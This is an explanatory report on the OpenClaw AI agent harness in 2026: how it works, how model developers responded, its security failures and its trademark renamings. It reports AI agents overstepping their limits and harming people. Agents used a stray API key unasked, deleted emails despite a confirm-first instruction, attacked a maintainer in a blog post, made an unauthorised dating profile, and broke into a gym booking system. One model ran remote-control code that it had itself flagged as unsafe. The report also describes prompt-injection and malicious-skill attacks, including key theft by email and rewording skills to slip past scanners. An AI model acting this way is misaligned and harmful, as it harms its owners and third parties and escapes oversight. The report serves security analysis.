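# How AI Model Developers Responded to OpenClaw in Early 2026

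## What OpenClaw is and how it runs on other companies' models

OpenClaw is a free, open-source personal agent, meaning software in which a language model chooses and carries out actions for its user, such as running commands or sending messages. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version in November 2025, and the project went viral in January 2026. OpenClaw runs on the user's own computer or on a rented server, and the user talks to it through a chat app such as WhatsApp or Telegram.

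OpenClaw is a harness, a program that gives a language model tools, memory and instructions and executes the model's actions. It has no model of its own and relies for its reasoning on one trained by another company, such as Anthropic's Claude or one of OpenAI's GPT models. These companies are model developers, and a person or project that builds or runs a system on their models is a downstream deployer. Steinberger and his contributors write OpenClaw's software, and each user decides what it may access, but the model developer decides who may use the model and on what terms. When OpenClaw became popular within a few weeks, the developers had to decide how to respond to a product they had neither built nor approved.

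### Origins and growth

Before OpenClaw, Steinberger spent 13 years on PSPDFKit, a toolkit for displaying PDF files, and sold it. In *Transcript for OpenClaw*, an early 2026 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, he describes how OpenClaw began. He had wanted an AI personal assistant since April 2025 but assumed the big AI labs would make one. In November, annoyed that none existed, he connected WhatsApp to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in about an hour. His program passed each incoming message to Claude Code on the command line and sent the answer back to the chat. He called it WhatsApp Relay.

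On a trip to Marrakesh, Steinberger sent the agent a voice message, although he had built support only for text and images. The agent still answered. It said it had received a file without an extension, identified the audio format from the file's header and converted it. Whisper, a speech-recognition program, wasn't installed, so the agent found an OpenAI key on the machine and, without asking, used it to send the recording to OpenAI, a second company, for transcription. Steinberger had requested none of these steps, and he was delighted.

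Around New Year he put his agent into a public group on Discord, another chat service. He had not yet built a sandbox, an environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the machine, and relied on a written instruction telling the agent to obey only him. Strangers tried to hack it while he kept working in the open. He says the surge of interest began then.

The usual measure of that surge is the number of stars on GitHub, the site that hosts the code, where a star works much like a bookmark. On 30 January 2026, when Steinberger announced the project's present name on the OpenClaw blog, he reported more than 100,000 stars and 2 million visitors in one week. On 15 February, Willison (2026) put the figure at 196,000, with 10,000 recorded code changes from 600 contributors, less than three months after the first change on 25 November. The count was 247,000 on 2 March and about 373,000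 in May. Stars show attention but are not a reliable count of users, since anyone can run the program without starring it.

OpenClaw is released under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter and sell the code without asking permission. Companies could therefore build their own services on it, and even Steinberger could not have withdrawn the copies people already had.

### How a request travels through the system

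Suppose a user sends OpenClaw a message from a phone: "Find the plumber's invoice and forward it to my accountant." The *Agent loop* page of OpenClaw's documentation describes the order of events, and the other documentation gives the details.

1. The message reaches the gateway. This is a single long-running process on the host machine that holds all the chat connections, among them WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and iMessage, as OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture* sets out. The gateway checks the sender first. Under the default setting a stranger receives a short pairing code, and the gateway ignores the message until the owner approves.
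2. The gateway finds the conversation to which the message belongs and places the request in a queue. Each conversation handles one request at a time, so that two runs cannot corrupt the same history.
3. OpenClaw assembles the context, meaning all the text that the model will receive. It contains standing instructions, a list of skills, notes from memory, the earlier conversation and descriptions of the tools that the owner's settings permit.
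4. OpenClaw selects a model and a credential and sends off the context. As freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains, this is a standard call to the model developer's programming interface (API), like one from any other program.
5. The model returns either text for the user or a request to use a tool, here perhaps a search of the mailbox for "plumber". OpenClaw runs the search on the machine and sends the result back to the model, which picks the next action: open the attachment, look up the accountant's address, send the email. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final answer. By default OpenClaw cuts off a run only after 48 hours.
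6. The answer goes back through the chat app, and OpenClaw saves the exchange to disk.

The model keeps nothing between calls. According to an early version of OpenClaw's *Memory*, it "remembers" only what the agent has written to plain text files on the host. One file holds lasting facts and decisions. Others hold daily notes, and OpenClaw loads today's and yesterday's when a conversation starts. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, OpenClaw replaces the older part with a summary. OpenClaw's later documentation describes a silent extra turn just before this, in which the model can save anything important. The memory files stay with the user, so someone who moves from Claude to a GPT model can change a setting and keep the same assistant, with its history and habits.

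### Skills and ClawHub

A skill is a folder with a file of instructions that tell the agent how to do a task, often accompanied by scripts. OpenClaw's *Skills* describes how the system loads skills. Some come with the installation, and users add others to a shared folder or to the agent's own workspace. OpenClaw inserts only a short list of each skill's name, description and location into the context, rather than every instruction file. The list takes up roughly 24 tokens per skill plus the length of those fields (a token is a fragment of text, about four characters long). For the duration of a run, OpenClaw can also give a skill the passwords or keys it needs.

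ClawHub is a free public directory for sharing skills, and everything in it is open to all, according to an early copy of OpenClaw's *ClawHub*. Users can download a skill into their workspace with one command. Workspace skills take precedence, so a downloaded skill overrides a built-in skill with the same name. The maintainers tell users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. This is sound advice, but it is a lot to expect of people who installed an assistant to save themselves work.

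### What the agent can reach, and when it acts unasked

OpenClaw's maintainers list the agent's powers in its security documentation. It can run any shell command, meaning any instruction the user could type to the operating system. It can also read and write files, use network services, operate a web browser and, if given access to WhatsApp, send messages to anyone. Phones and other computers that the owner pairs with the gateway can give it access to a camera, screen recording and location. *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis*, an article from the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, adds passwords, API secrets, browser history and cookies to the list. Cookies keep a browser logged in, so a program that holds one can often act as the user without a password.

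By default, OpenClaw runs commands on the host machine without asking the owner for approval, and its sandbox is off. The maintainers say they deliberately made running without approval the default for the user's convenience. They assume each gateway has one trusted owner, and they provide a stricter configuration and an audit command for anyone who wants less exposure. The documentation has changed often since January 2026, so some settings may differ from those early users had.

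OpenClaw stores the credentials for chat accounts and models on the same machine, mostly in files under one folder, next to transcripts of past conversations. Any program that can read that folder can read the transcripts too.

OpenClaw can act without a message from the user. Its heartbeat feature calls the model at a fixed interval, every 30 minutes by default, or every hour if the user pays through an Anthropic subscription. The standard prompt is an instruction to read a checklist and follow it. A typical checklist covers urgent email, upcoming meetings and unfinished tasks. If nothing needs attention, the model returns a fixed code word, which OpenClaw discards, so the user sees nothing. The agent can also create scheduled jobs that continue after the conversation ends.

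A heartbeat is a full turn of the agent, with the same tools as any other turn. The maintainers estimate that a heartbeat carrying the whole conversation history can send about 100,000 tokens to the model. At one heartbeat every half hour, that is 4.8 million tokens a day, even if the user asks for nothing. Users can reduce this to a few thousand tokens per heartbeat by starting each one in a fresh session.

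### Two ways to pay for the model

An API key is a credential that a customer obtains from the model developer and gives to OpenClaw. The developer bills by the amount of text processed, so a busy agent costs its owner more. An early version of OpenClaw's *Authentication* recommended using an API key for Anthropic's models.

The alternative is to log in with a flat-rate subscription that the user already has for Claude or ChatGPT. The user signs in on the developer's website, which issues an OAuth token, a credential that lets a program act for the account without knowing its password. OpenClaw's *OAuth* explains that OpenClaw stores this token on the host, along with a second token for renewing the first when it expires. zhanghandong's *Appendix G* describes the same mechanism in Claude Code, which uses the token to call Anthropic's API directly, without an API key.

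A user with an API key pays for each heartbeat, while under a flat-rate subscription the model developer covers the cost up to the plan's limits. Anthropic sets the limits of its Pro and Max plans on the assumption of ordinary individual use, which poorly describes an agent that works through the night.

OpenAI explicitly supports subscription logins in outside tools such as OpenClaw. Anthropic's position has been stricter and less consistent. Anthropic's *Legal and compliance*, in wording from after February 2026, states that subscription logins are for Claude Code and its other native applications, and that developers who build products on Claude should use API keys. OpenClaw's maintainers later wrote, on an unknown date, that Anthropic staff had told them their kind of use was allowed again.

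The developer can see much the same information on both routes. It receives the full context of every call, including passages from any email or file the agent has opened and any command output that OpenClaw reports back. Businesses can arrange for Anthropic to retain none of it. The developer can't see files the agent never opens or the effects of a command beyond its reported output. It may also be unable to tell from a single call whether the owner approved an action or was asleep at the time.

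The model developer can train its model to refuse certain requests, and it can filter inputs, limit the rate of calls and suspend accounts. It cannot turn on the sandbox on a user's laptop or make OpenClaw ask before it deletes a file. When users connect through a subscription, the developer can also restrict the token to its own applications. From early 2026, Anthropic's servers rejected some outside programs with an error message stating that the credential was valid only for Claude Code. API keys are not restricted this way, because developers issue them so that customers can call the model from their own software. Anthropic also applies different contracts to the two routes, with commercial terms for API customers and consumer terms for Free, Pro and Max subscribers.

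### Running a model locally

A user can avoid both routes with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download. OpenClaw then sends its calls to a program on the same machine or network, so the model's developer never receives them and cannot filter requests, revoke access or know that the agent exists. The developer can influence the model's use only through its original training and licence, and a technically able user can train the model further.

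The obstacle to running models locally is quality. OpenClaw's *Local models* advises at least two top-specification Mac Studio computers or equivalent graphics hardware, at $30,000 or more, for comfortable use. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent*, however, recommends models for consumer graphics cards with as little as 12 gigabytes of memory. NVIDIA sells those cards, and a model that runs on one may still handle long tasks poorly. OpenClaw's maintainers also warn that local models run without the filters that hosted services apply, and that small models are more vulnerable to malicious instructions.

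Users can combine the approaches. The same documentation includes a configuration that uses Claude and switches to a local model when Claude is unavailable. With this setup, losing access to Claude would weaken the agent but not necessarily stop it.

### Prompt injection and safety frameworks

Prompt injection is text placed in an email, web page or file that the model mistakes for its user's instructions. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the indirect form. In the direct form, the attacker sends the message to the agent. Prompt injection is dangerous because a model receives its instructions and the content it reads in the same stream of text and has no reliable way to tell them apart.

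Indirect prompt injection matters most for OpenClaw, because an agent that only its owner can message still reads the owner's inbox. Zhang and colleagues note that an attacker can also plant text in the agent's memory, where it affects later sessions, or distribute it in a skill on a marketplace such as ClawHub. OpenClaw's maintainers acknowledge that prompt injection remains unsolved. They advise owners to limit the agent's access and choose the strongest recent model, and they usually close prompt injection reports unless the attack also gets past one of the software's own barriers. OpenClaw's safety therefore depends partly on how well model developers have trained their models to resist these attacks, while the damage from a successful attack depends on permissions that those developers do not set.

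A safety framework is a model developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests its models for and what safeguards each level of risk requires. It usually sets capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. With each model, the developer publishes a system card that describes its tests, the risks it found and its safeguards.

### Timeline, January to April 2026

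The sources give only the month for two of Anthropic's steps. Nino's *Anthropic Bans OAuth Token Usage in Third-Party Tools* covers the February rule, and zhanghandong dates the ban on third-party tools to April.

- **Early 2026:** Anthropic's servers begin to reject subscription logins from some outside programs.
- **27 January:** Steinberger renames the project from Clawdbot to Moltbot after a trademark request from Anthropic.
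- **30 January:** Steinberger renames it OpenClaw.
- **14 February:** Steinberger announces that he is joining OpenAI.
- **February:** Anthropic publishes a rule against consumer subscription tokens in third-party tools.
- **February:** Google restricts subscribers who used their accounts with OpenClaw.
- **February:** Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, comments publicly on OpenClaw's security.
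- **By 12 March:** Tencent and Z.ai announce services that use OpenClaw.
- **April:** Anthropic bans third-party tools from its subscriptions.

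## Security failures that followed from its broad access

Someone who takes over an OpenClaw agent can read the owner's files and email, use the stored credentials and run commands on the computer, whereas a hacked chatbot account exposes conversations. Common mistakes in new software, such as a missing password check, therefore had unusually serious consequences. From January 2026, researchers and users also reported failures that conventional programs don't have, in which the model followed instructions in a stranger's text or did something the owner had never requested.

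### Gateways open to the internet

By default, the gateway accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. Some early users opened it to outside connections, either by changing this setting or by putting other software in front of the gateway. Jamieson O'Reilly of the security firm Dvuln was among the first to look for exposed gateways. He searched Shodan, an index of devices connected to the internet, and found more than 1,800 exposed control panels within seconds, according to the security blog HackingPassion. Eight had no authentication, so any visitor could run commands and view the configuration. Forty-seven had working authentication, and the rest fell somewhere in between.

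The gateway was vulnerable because it treated any connection that appeared to come from its own machine as the owner's. People who run a server often put it behind a reverse proxy, a program that receives outside traffic and passes it on. Unless the proxy also passed on where a connection came from, the gateway treated strangers on the internet as the owner. The security company Tenable advised users to set a gateway password and check the proxy's settings.

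SecurityWeek reports that Censys, an internet-scanning company, counted 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January. CoClaw's *The OpenClaw Security Nightmare* reports other counts as high as 42,000. These figures cover gateways that outsiders could reach, but O'Reilly's search suggests that only a small minority were completely open. The rest relied on a login, which might have had flaws.

Since version 2.0 in August, the installer has blocked any network installation that would expose OpenClaw without authentication, according to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*.

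### Flaws in OpenClaw's own code

The best-known vulnerability, CVE-2026-25253, has a severity score of 8.8 out of 10. Mav Levin described it for the security firm depthfirst, and the project patched it in January. As the security company Adversa AI explains, a malicious web page could make OpenClaw's control panel send the attacker the token that proves the owner's identity. The attacker could then connect to the gateway through the victim's browser, switch off the protections and run commands. Keeping the gateway off the internet didn't prevent this, because the victim's browser could already reach it.

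Oasis Security reported a similar problem in which a malicious page could take over a locally installed agent during ordinary browsing, without any browser plugin (summarised in Wang, Ba and colleagues, *Security of OpenClaw Agents*, 2026). In both cases, the owner could have followed every recommendation about network settings and still lost control of the machine.

In February AISLE, a company that searches for vulnerabilities with its own AI system, said it had disclosed the flaws described in 15 of the 73 security advisories the OpenClaw project had published by then. By the end of April the project had published more than 500.

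Trail of Bits, a security firm, later audited the code under a programme run by OpenAI. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes how security engineers in the programme check each finding before it reaches a project's maintainers, then help them write and test the fix. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, two of high severity, 16 medium and six low. The project fixed all those that needed action. Trail of Bits used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to help with the search, and its staff reviewed the findings.

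Several of the flaws arose because OpenClaw failed to carry permissions through when one request led to a chain of further actions. It sometimes had several internal names for the same thing, which made its checks inconsistent, and it sometimes checked one resource and then acted on another. A long-running task could also keep access that the owner had since withdrawn. These are familiar programming errors, but an agent creates many opportunities for them because a single message may start dozens of actions over several hours.

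Reports of security flaws continued after the audit. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026), published on 26 September, lists a high-severity flaw in OpenClaw's connection to Slack. The software failed to check whether a request had permission.

### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Cisco's AI security team published a test of one third-party skill on 28 January. The skill sent data to an outside party and used prompt injection, both without the user's knowledge. Cisco's researchers blamed the skill repository for doing too little to vet uploads. Wang, Ba and colleagues report that Cisco also surveyed about 31,000 public agent skills and found at least one vulnerability in 26% of them. That figure includes carelessly written skills as well as malicious ones, so it is a poor guide to how many developers meant harm.

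After the discovery of malicious packages, OpenClaw arranged for VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, to scan every ClawHub upload. This helps with known malicious programs but is less suited to skills whose harmful part is plain English telling the model to do something it shouldn't. Trail of Bits reports that its researchers got past ClawHub's malicious-skill detector, Cisco's scanner and three other scanners. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more malicious skills, including two that stole information from Macs.

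The automated scanning also wrongly marked some skills as suspicious. According to a post on the OpenClaw blog, the team closed more than 700 moderation issues on ClawHub in one month, and about 460 of them were appeals over these errors. A stricter filter would stop more attacks but presumably produce more appeals.

The model can also protect users by refusing a skill's malicious instructions, but a better model helped little against an attacker who could keep trying. Zhang and colleagues automatically reworded ten malicious skills in search of versions that worked. They found working versions of all ten when OpenClaw ran on Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and of nine when it ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

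### Stolen keys and configuration files

OpenClaw kept credentials in readable files in a folder with a known name, so a thief could steal them without attacking the agent. Adversa AI predicted that this folder would become a standard target for infostealers, programs that search a computer for passwords and keys and send them to a criminal. Anyone who copied the folder could gain access to the owner's chat accounts and use paid AI models at the owner's expense.

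Criminals spread such programs partly by exploiting OpenClaw's popularity. The two Mac infostealers that Fadilpašić reported came as skills. Other criminals offered fake "Clawdbot Agent" extensions for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, which Tenable says installed trojans and remote-access software. Fraudsters had also seized Steinberger's old account names during the January renaming and used them to promote a fake cryptocurrency.

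The project has since changed OpenClaw so that the agent increasingly works with references to stored credentials, which keeps the credentials themselves out of prompts, logs and transcripts. This makes accidental leaks less likely, but it doesn't protect against malware that can read the place where OpenClaw stores the credentials.

### Prompt injection

A researcher extracted a user's private key in five minutes using only an email, according to Rekt News, a site that covers cryptocurrency thefts. The attack required no conventional software flaw because the agent could read incoming mail, had access to the key, and treated text from a stranger as an instruction.

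*Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat et al., 2026) explains how far such an attack might go. The IBM Research team examined OpenClaw's code as it stood in February 2026 and found that hostile instructions could reach the model even through a photograph taken by a paired phone. Because OpenClaw usually ran with all its owner's permissions, it could also alter its own program and settings. In theory, an attacker could use one injected instruction to make the agent switch off its security features, which would make the next attack easier. The researchers call this an intrinsic result of letting the agent act as the user, so patching a single bug would not remove it.

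### Moltbook's exposed database

In late January, at the time of the first renaming, the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a social network where AI agents, many of them running OpenClaw, post and reply to one another. It went viral and brought OpenClaw more users. On 1 February, the news site 404 Media reported that Moltbook's database was exposed and that anyone could take control of any agent on the site.

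OpenClaw's developers did not run Moltbook and could not have secured its database. The failure still affected their users, because an agent takes in text from strangers every time it reads a social network. Within days, reporters from Wired and The Verge had also shown that some of the supposed agents on Moltbook were humans. A post might therefore come from another agent, a person posing as one, or someone who had taken over an agent's account.

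### Agents that went beyond their instructions

In February, an OpenClaw agent run by Summer Yue, an AI alignment researcher at Meta, deleted a large number of emails from her inbox even though she had told it to confirm before acting (Krebs on Security, 2026). She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

An instruction like this is only text in the model's context. The model may fail to follow it, and the summary of a long conversation may leave it out. A confirmation step in the harness would have held back each deletion until Yue approved it, whatever the model produced.

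That same month, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, closed the request because it was evidently the work of an AI. The account replied with a link to a blog post that attacked him personally, accusing him of gatekeeping and prejudice. Willison concluded that the account was an agent running on OpenClaw. It is less clear how much its owner had told it to do, which affects who is to blame.

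Jack Luo, a computer science student, had told his agent to explore what it could do and connect to platforms for agents. He later discovered that it had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site, and was screening possible matches. He said the profile didn't represent him authentically. The news agency AFP found another prominent profile on the site that used a Malaysian model's photographs without her consent.

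In August, TechSpot reports, an Australian man asked his OpenClaw agent to book a morning gym class, and the agent found a flaw in the booking software that let it reserve places months further ahead than the gym allowed. Without being told to, it then broke into the system and moved him up the queue.

All of these cases happened without an attacker. The owner had given the agent a broad goal and broad permissions, and the agent did something that those permissions allowed but the owner hadn't foreseen. Steinberger's agent had done the same with his voice message in Marrakesh. He welcomed the result, but a general rule that would have stopped the gym agent might well have stopped his too.

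### How much of the risk comes from the harness

In *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) used 205 test cases to try to measure how often an agent resists attacks, which incidents alone don't show. The cases fall into 13 categories based on MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods. They follow the course of an intrusion, from gathering information about a system to stealing credentials, spreading to other machines and destroying data.

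The team, from Xidian University and the telecoms company China Unicom, tested OpenClaw and five commercial products built on it. Attacks succeeded 16% of the time against MiniMax's MaxClaw, about 20% against OpenClaw itself running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, 30% against Volcano Engine's ArkClaw, 41% against Moonshot AI's KimiClaw, 50% against Zhipu AI's AutoClaw and 55% against Tencent's QClaw. Most of these figures can't be used to separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, because both changed from one product to the next. QClaw, for example, ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and AutoClaw on GLM-4.6V.

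Two comparisons hold either OpenClaw or the model constant. The researchers ran OpenClaw on two models, and they ran one of them, Kimi K2.5, in both OpenClaw and KimiClaw. The table gives the number of successful attacks overall and in six of the 13 categories.

| Type of attack (number of cases) | OpenClaw with GPT-5.4 mini | OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5 | KimiClaw with Kimi K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All categories (205) | 40 | 50 | 84 |
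| Reconnaissance (14) | 10 | 12 | 14 |
| Preparing resources for an attack (14) | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Running malicious code (12) | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Stealing credentials (14) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Moving to other machines (12) | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Sending data out (15) | 0 | 3 | 0 |

In this experiment, changing the harness around Kimi K2.5 added 34 successful attacks (about 17 percentage points), more than three times the 10 (about 5 points) added by changing the model within OpenClaw. Wang, Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to KimiClaw's closer integration of tools, better continuity across many steps and more permissive behaviour at run time. This many attacks succeeded against KimiClaw even though its web interface blocks messages that contain certain sensitive terms.

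The ratio comes from one pair of models and one pair of harnesses, and other pairs might give a different one. The effect also varied with the kind of attack. On the same model, KimiClaw allowed far more attempts to reach other machines than OpenClaw did, but it blocked every attempt to send data out, while OpenClaw allowed three. GPT-5.4 mini refused all 14 attempts on credentials, which suggests that a developer's training can matter a good deal for the most sensitive requests. Fully separating the model's share of the risk from the harness's would require running the same cases on each model alone, but many of them make no sense for a system that can only answer in text.

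A successful attack does not always mean harm. With GPT-5.4 mini, 26 of OpenClaw's 40 failures involved looking around a system or its network, often through commands that administrators use every day. Other failures were plainly dangerous, such as when the agent returned a private key in full, reached files outside its permitted workspace, or decoded a disguised command and planned to carry it out.

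### The same weaknesses in commercial agents

Eykholt and colleagues provide evidence against attributing much of this record to sloppy open-source development. The two penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) in their paper's title took place in 2025 and targeted proprietary agents, which were developed under stricter coding standards and formal review.

The first was an assistant that diagnosed and fixed bugs reported on GitHub. Someone without permission to change the code could hide instructions in a bug report. The page would look harmless to a human reader, but the assistant would receive the full text. The developers had restricted the assistant to a list of approved commands, but some of these could launch other commands. The testers gained control of the machine that hosted the assistant and found that they could access copies of other users' code. The assistant's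 developers had regarded a user's request for a review as consent to "any and all actions performed by the agent". Eykholt and colleagues reject this because users can't consent to instructions they can't see.

The second product let customers build their own agents and ran their code on the company's servers. When the testers asked for code to open a remote-control connection, the model flagged it as potentially unsafe, then wrote and ran it anyway. Data from earlier sessions remained in storage, where another customer might have found it.

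In OpenClaw, by contrast, the paper found substantial defences, most of them lists of approved people, tools and devices. It criticised these rules for applying at several levels with complicated precedence between them, so that a user could easily write a policy that did something unintended. An automatic audit may not catch such a mistake, because the policy is valid. The paper recommends ready-made sandboxes that developers can add with little expertise, since neither ordinary developers nor users can be expected to master this subject.

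### Steinberger's reply, and the defaults

Steinberger answered his critics in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, a post on the OpenClaw blog. Between 10 January and 30 April, the project received 1,309 security reports, of which it published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. It rejected 95 of the 109 reports labelled critical. He writes that many only described what the software is meant to do, such as run commands, or the risks of a mode already marked as dangerous.

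His main example is *Agents of Chaos*, a February paper in which twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks. He says they gave the agents administrator rights and broad shell access, disabled guardrails and used no sandbox, then presented the results as typical of the normal product. OpenClaw is meant for one trusted person per agent, and anyone who shares an agent with strangers also lets them use its powers.

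This is partly fair. Ordinary users would not start with administrator rights and disabled guardrails, and someone who opens a gateway to the internet has changed the default. A person who already holds the owner's token can act as the owner, so reporting this as a flaw wastes the maintainers' time.

But two of the conditions he objects to, broad shell access and no sandbox, were close to the defaults for new users. Eykholt and colleagues confirmed in their code review that the main session had no sandbox in February. CVE-2026-25253 did not depend on a reckless configuration either. The project itself accepted the issues in the 535 published reports, nearly five a day, as flaws.

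The count of invalid reports also depends on the project's own definition. Its security policy lists expected behaviours, and any report about one of them is invalid. This is a sensible way to sort a large number of reports, many of them worthless, but it doesn't show whether the expected behaviour is safe for the people who installed the program.

An OpenClaw maintainer known as Shadow warned on Discord that the software was far too dangerous for anyone who couldn't use a command line. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher quoted in Fortune (2026), credits the documentation with trying to alert users but thinks most of them are unlikely to understand the problems fully. He says more access makes such an agent both more interesting and more dangerous. The Dutch data protection authority warned against using OpenClaw on systems with privacy-sensitive data, and in March the Chinese government restricted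 its use in state bodies.

Steinberger's post also lists fixes for problems including faulty authentication, sandbox bypasses and errors in command approval. The team moved functions out of the core program into plugins, so there is less code to attack. By then, model developers were helping to secure a harness that others controlled. NVIDIA contributed engineering time, Tencent provided full-time maintainers, and OpenAI gave the project its Codex Security tool and free use of its models.

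### OpenClaw 2.0 and later releases

Version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, contained about half of all the code contributions the project had ever merged. According to the announcement on the OpenClaw blog, the release was mainly meant to simplify installation and rebuild the browser app. New users could start their first conversation sooner and finish the setup by talking to the agent, which was likely to bring in people with less technical knowledge than the early adopters.

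The release improved security. TechSpot lists masked requests for credentials, which keep secrets out of the chat history and the model's context, and optional support for the password manager 1Password. Users could see where a plugin came from before installing it. Approval for an automated task now expired if the task's behaviour changed.

Sandboxing remained off by default, which the technology news site The Register made a central criticism in its review the next day. The headline described OpenClaw's security as a "slow-burning" fire. The reviewer also objected that the new store for passwords and API keys didn't encrypt them on disk, and complained more broadly that the project had made the software accessible to more people without making it secure by default.

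Version 2.0 also let several people share a live session with an agent. An administrator can, for example, limit a colleague to reading or to suggesting changes. The Register pointed out that no network or file system barrier backs up these controls. Help Net Security notes that OpenClaw's developers had openly said the controls were not a security boundary. A team that relies on them to keep untrusted colleagues apart would be making the mistake that Steinberger had warned about in his reply to *Agents of Chaos*.

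ClawBeat's *I Tested OpenClaw's Security Boundaries* (2026) summarises a test of version 2026.9.3 by Parvez Mohammed, who ran the agent on a Mac mini with a small local model. The agent read, changed and deleted files outside its configured workspace, although it refused one request to create a file there. It could also run commands on the host. OpenClaw's built-in audit correctly warned that the sandbox was off, so a user who ran the audit and understood the warning could have turned the sandbox on. In October the project released OpenClaw *v2026.10.1*, whose headline features were a way to discover installed skills, support for MCP Apps, which let tools supply interactive interfaces, and full backups.

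### Who could have prevented each failure

The table covers four parties. ClawHub, the skill directory, has its own column even though OpenClaw's team maintains it, because vetting uploads is a different job from writing the software. "Partly" means the party could have made the failure less likely or less harmful.

| Failure | User | OpenClaw project | Skill directory | Model developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
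| Gateway open to the internet | Yes, by keeping it local or setting a password | Yes, by refusing to start without authentication | No | No |
| Flaw in OpenClaw's code | Partly, by installing updates | Yes | No | Partly, by helping to find flaws |
| Malicious skill | Partly, by reading it before installation | Partly, with a sandbox on by default | Partly, by vetting uploads | Partly, by training the model to refuse |
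| Stolen keys and configuration files | Partly, by avoiding untrusted downloads | Partly, with encrypted storage | Partly, by removing infostealers | Partly, by cancelling stolen model keys |
| Prompt injection | Partly, by limiting access | Partly, by requiring approval for risky actions | Only where a skill carries the text | Partly, by training the model to resist |
| Moltbook's exposed database | Only by staying off the site | No | No | No (Moltbook's operator could have) |
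| Agent exceeding its instructions | Partly, with narrower permissions | Partly, with confirmation enforced by the program | No | Partly, by training the model to keep within instructions |

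## Anthropic's trademark request and the two name changes

In late January 2026, as researchers were finding the first exposed gateways, Anthropic asked Steinberger to rename the project because "Clawdbot" sounded like "Claude". He renamed it twice within days, first to Moltbot and then to OpenClaw. During the first change, strangers seized several of his accounts and used some of them to spread malware.

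### A pun on Claude

The name WhatsApp Relay stopped fitting once the program also worked on Discord. Steinberger had meanwhile tired of his agent's manner, which was Claude Code's, and told it to write its own instructions and name itself. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he describes the lobster theme that followed as a joke without a plan. At first the lobster lived in a TARDIS, the time machine from *Doctor Who*, which represented the harness. He based a second name on that joke but found it awkward to say. As more people arrived, he bought a web address for a third name, Clawdbot, after the agent, which he called Clawd. He liked that the name was short and didn't expect the project to grow so large.

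In his naming history on the OpenClaw blog, Steinberger calls Clawd a playful pun on "Claude" with a claw. He also believed that no trademark prevented him from using the name. According to Secure Your Trademark's *Anthropic Forces "Clawdbot" to Rebrand as "Moltbot"*, an article from a firm that sells trademark services, he had searched for a "Clawdbot" mark and found none. But a search for that exact word couldn't establish whether it was too close to "Claude", which Anthropic had applied to register in February 2023.

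### The emails and the first change

Just as the project took off, probably on about 25 January, Steinberger received what he calls a very friendly email from an Anthropic employee. The company disliked the name, and he had to change it fast. He asked for two days because he needed a matching set of web domains, social media handles and software package names, and many good domains were already privately owned and expensive. He says he didn't sleep for two nights. He then learned from a second friendly email that the lawyers were getting uneasy, which added to the pressure. He settled on Moltbot because he had the domains for it.

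The name Moltbot came from a brainstorm with users on Discord at five in the morning. It refers to moulting, when a lobster sheds its shell to grow. Steinberger announced it on 27 January with the words "New shell, same lobster soul" (Business Today, *Why viral AI assistant Clawdbot was forced to become Moltbot*, 2026). The mascot, previously Clawd, became Molty.

That day he also wrote on X, "I was forced to rename the account by Anthropic", and added that it wasn't his decision. The Hans India's *Clawdbot Rebrands as Moltbot After Anthropic Trademark Dispute* quotes the opening of the post, which addresses "Crypto folks". Cryptocurrency traders had been creating tokens around the project and pestering him about them, so he had a reason to stress that the name change wasn't his idea.

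He was much warmer about how Anthropic had made the request. On the evening of the change, he told TBPN, a live technology talk show, that the company had been "really nice" and had sent someone internal instead of its lawyers, although the timeline was "a bit rough". Three days later, he wrote "Fair enough" about the request on the project's blog. He had no real choice about the name, but he thought Anthropic had told him so politely.

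### Who wrote, and how long it took

Accounts differ on who at Anthropic contacted Steinberger. In both interviews he says it was an employee, but on the blog he says it was "Anthropic's legal team". It's FOSS, in *What is this Clawdbot, Err Moltbot, Everyone's Screaming About?*, refers to trademark lawyers, and The Information attributes both renamings to "legal threats". An employee outside the legal department may have written on the lawyers' behalf, which would explain most of the difference but not The Information's account of the second renaming. TechCrunch's *OpenClaw's AI assistants are now building their own social network* reports that Anthropic did not prompt that one, and Steinberger says he made the change because he disliked the name Moltbot.

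Accounts also differ on how long the talks lasted. GleanMark's *Clawdbot Lost Its Name in 10 Seconds* (2026) describes an "overnight" rebrand, while Steinberger remembers at least two days between the first email and the name change. Steinberger's version deserves more weight because he took part in the talks, although he gave his fullest account weeks later.

Almost nothing is available from Anthropic's side, and the company declined to comment to TechCrunch. Some writers have supplied a reason for the request. Coding Beauty's newsletter article *I can't believe what Anthropic just did to Clawdbot*, for example, presents it as standard behaviour for a company that must enforce its trademarks. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the newsletter, not from Anthropic.

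### Likelihood of confusion

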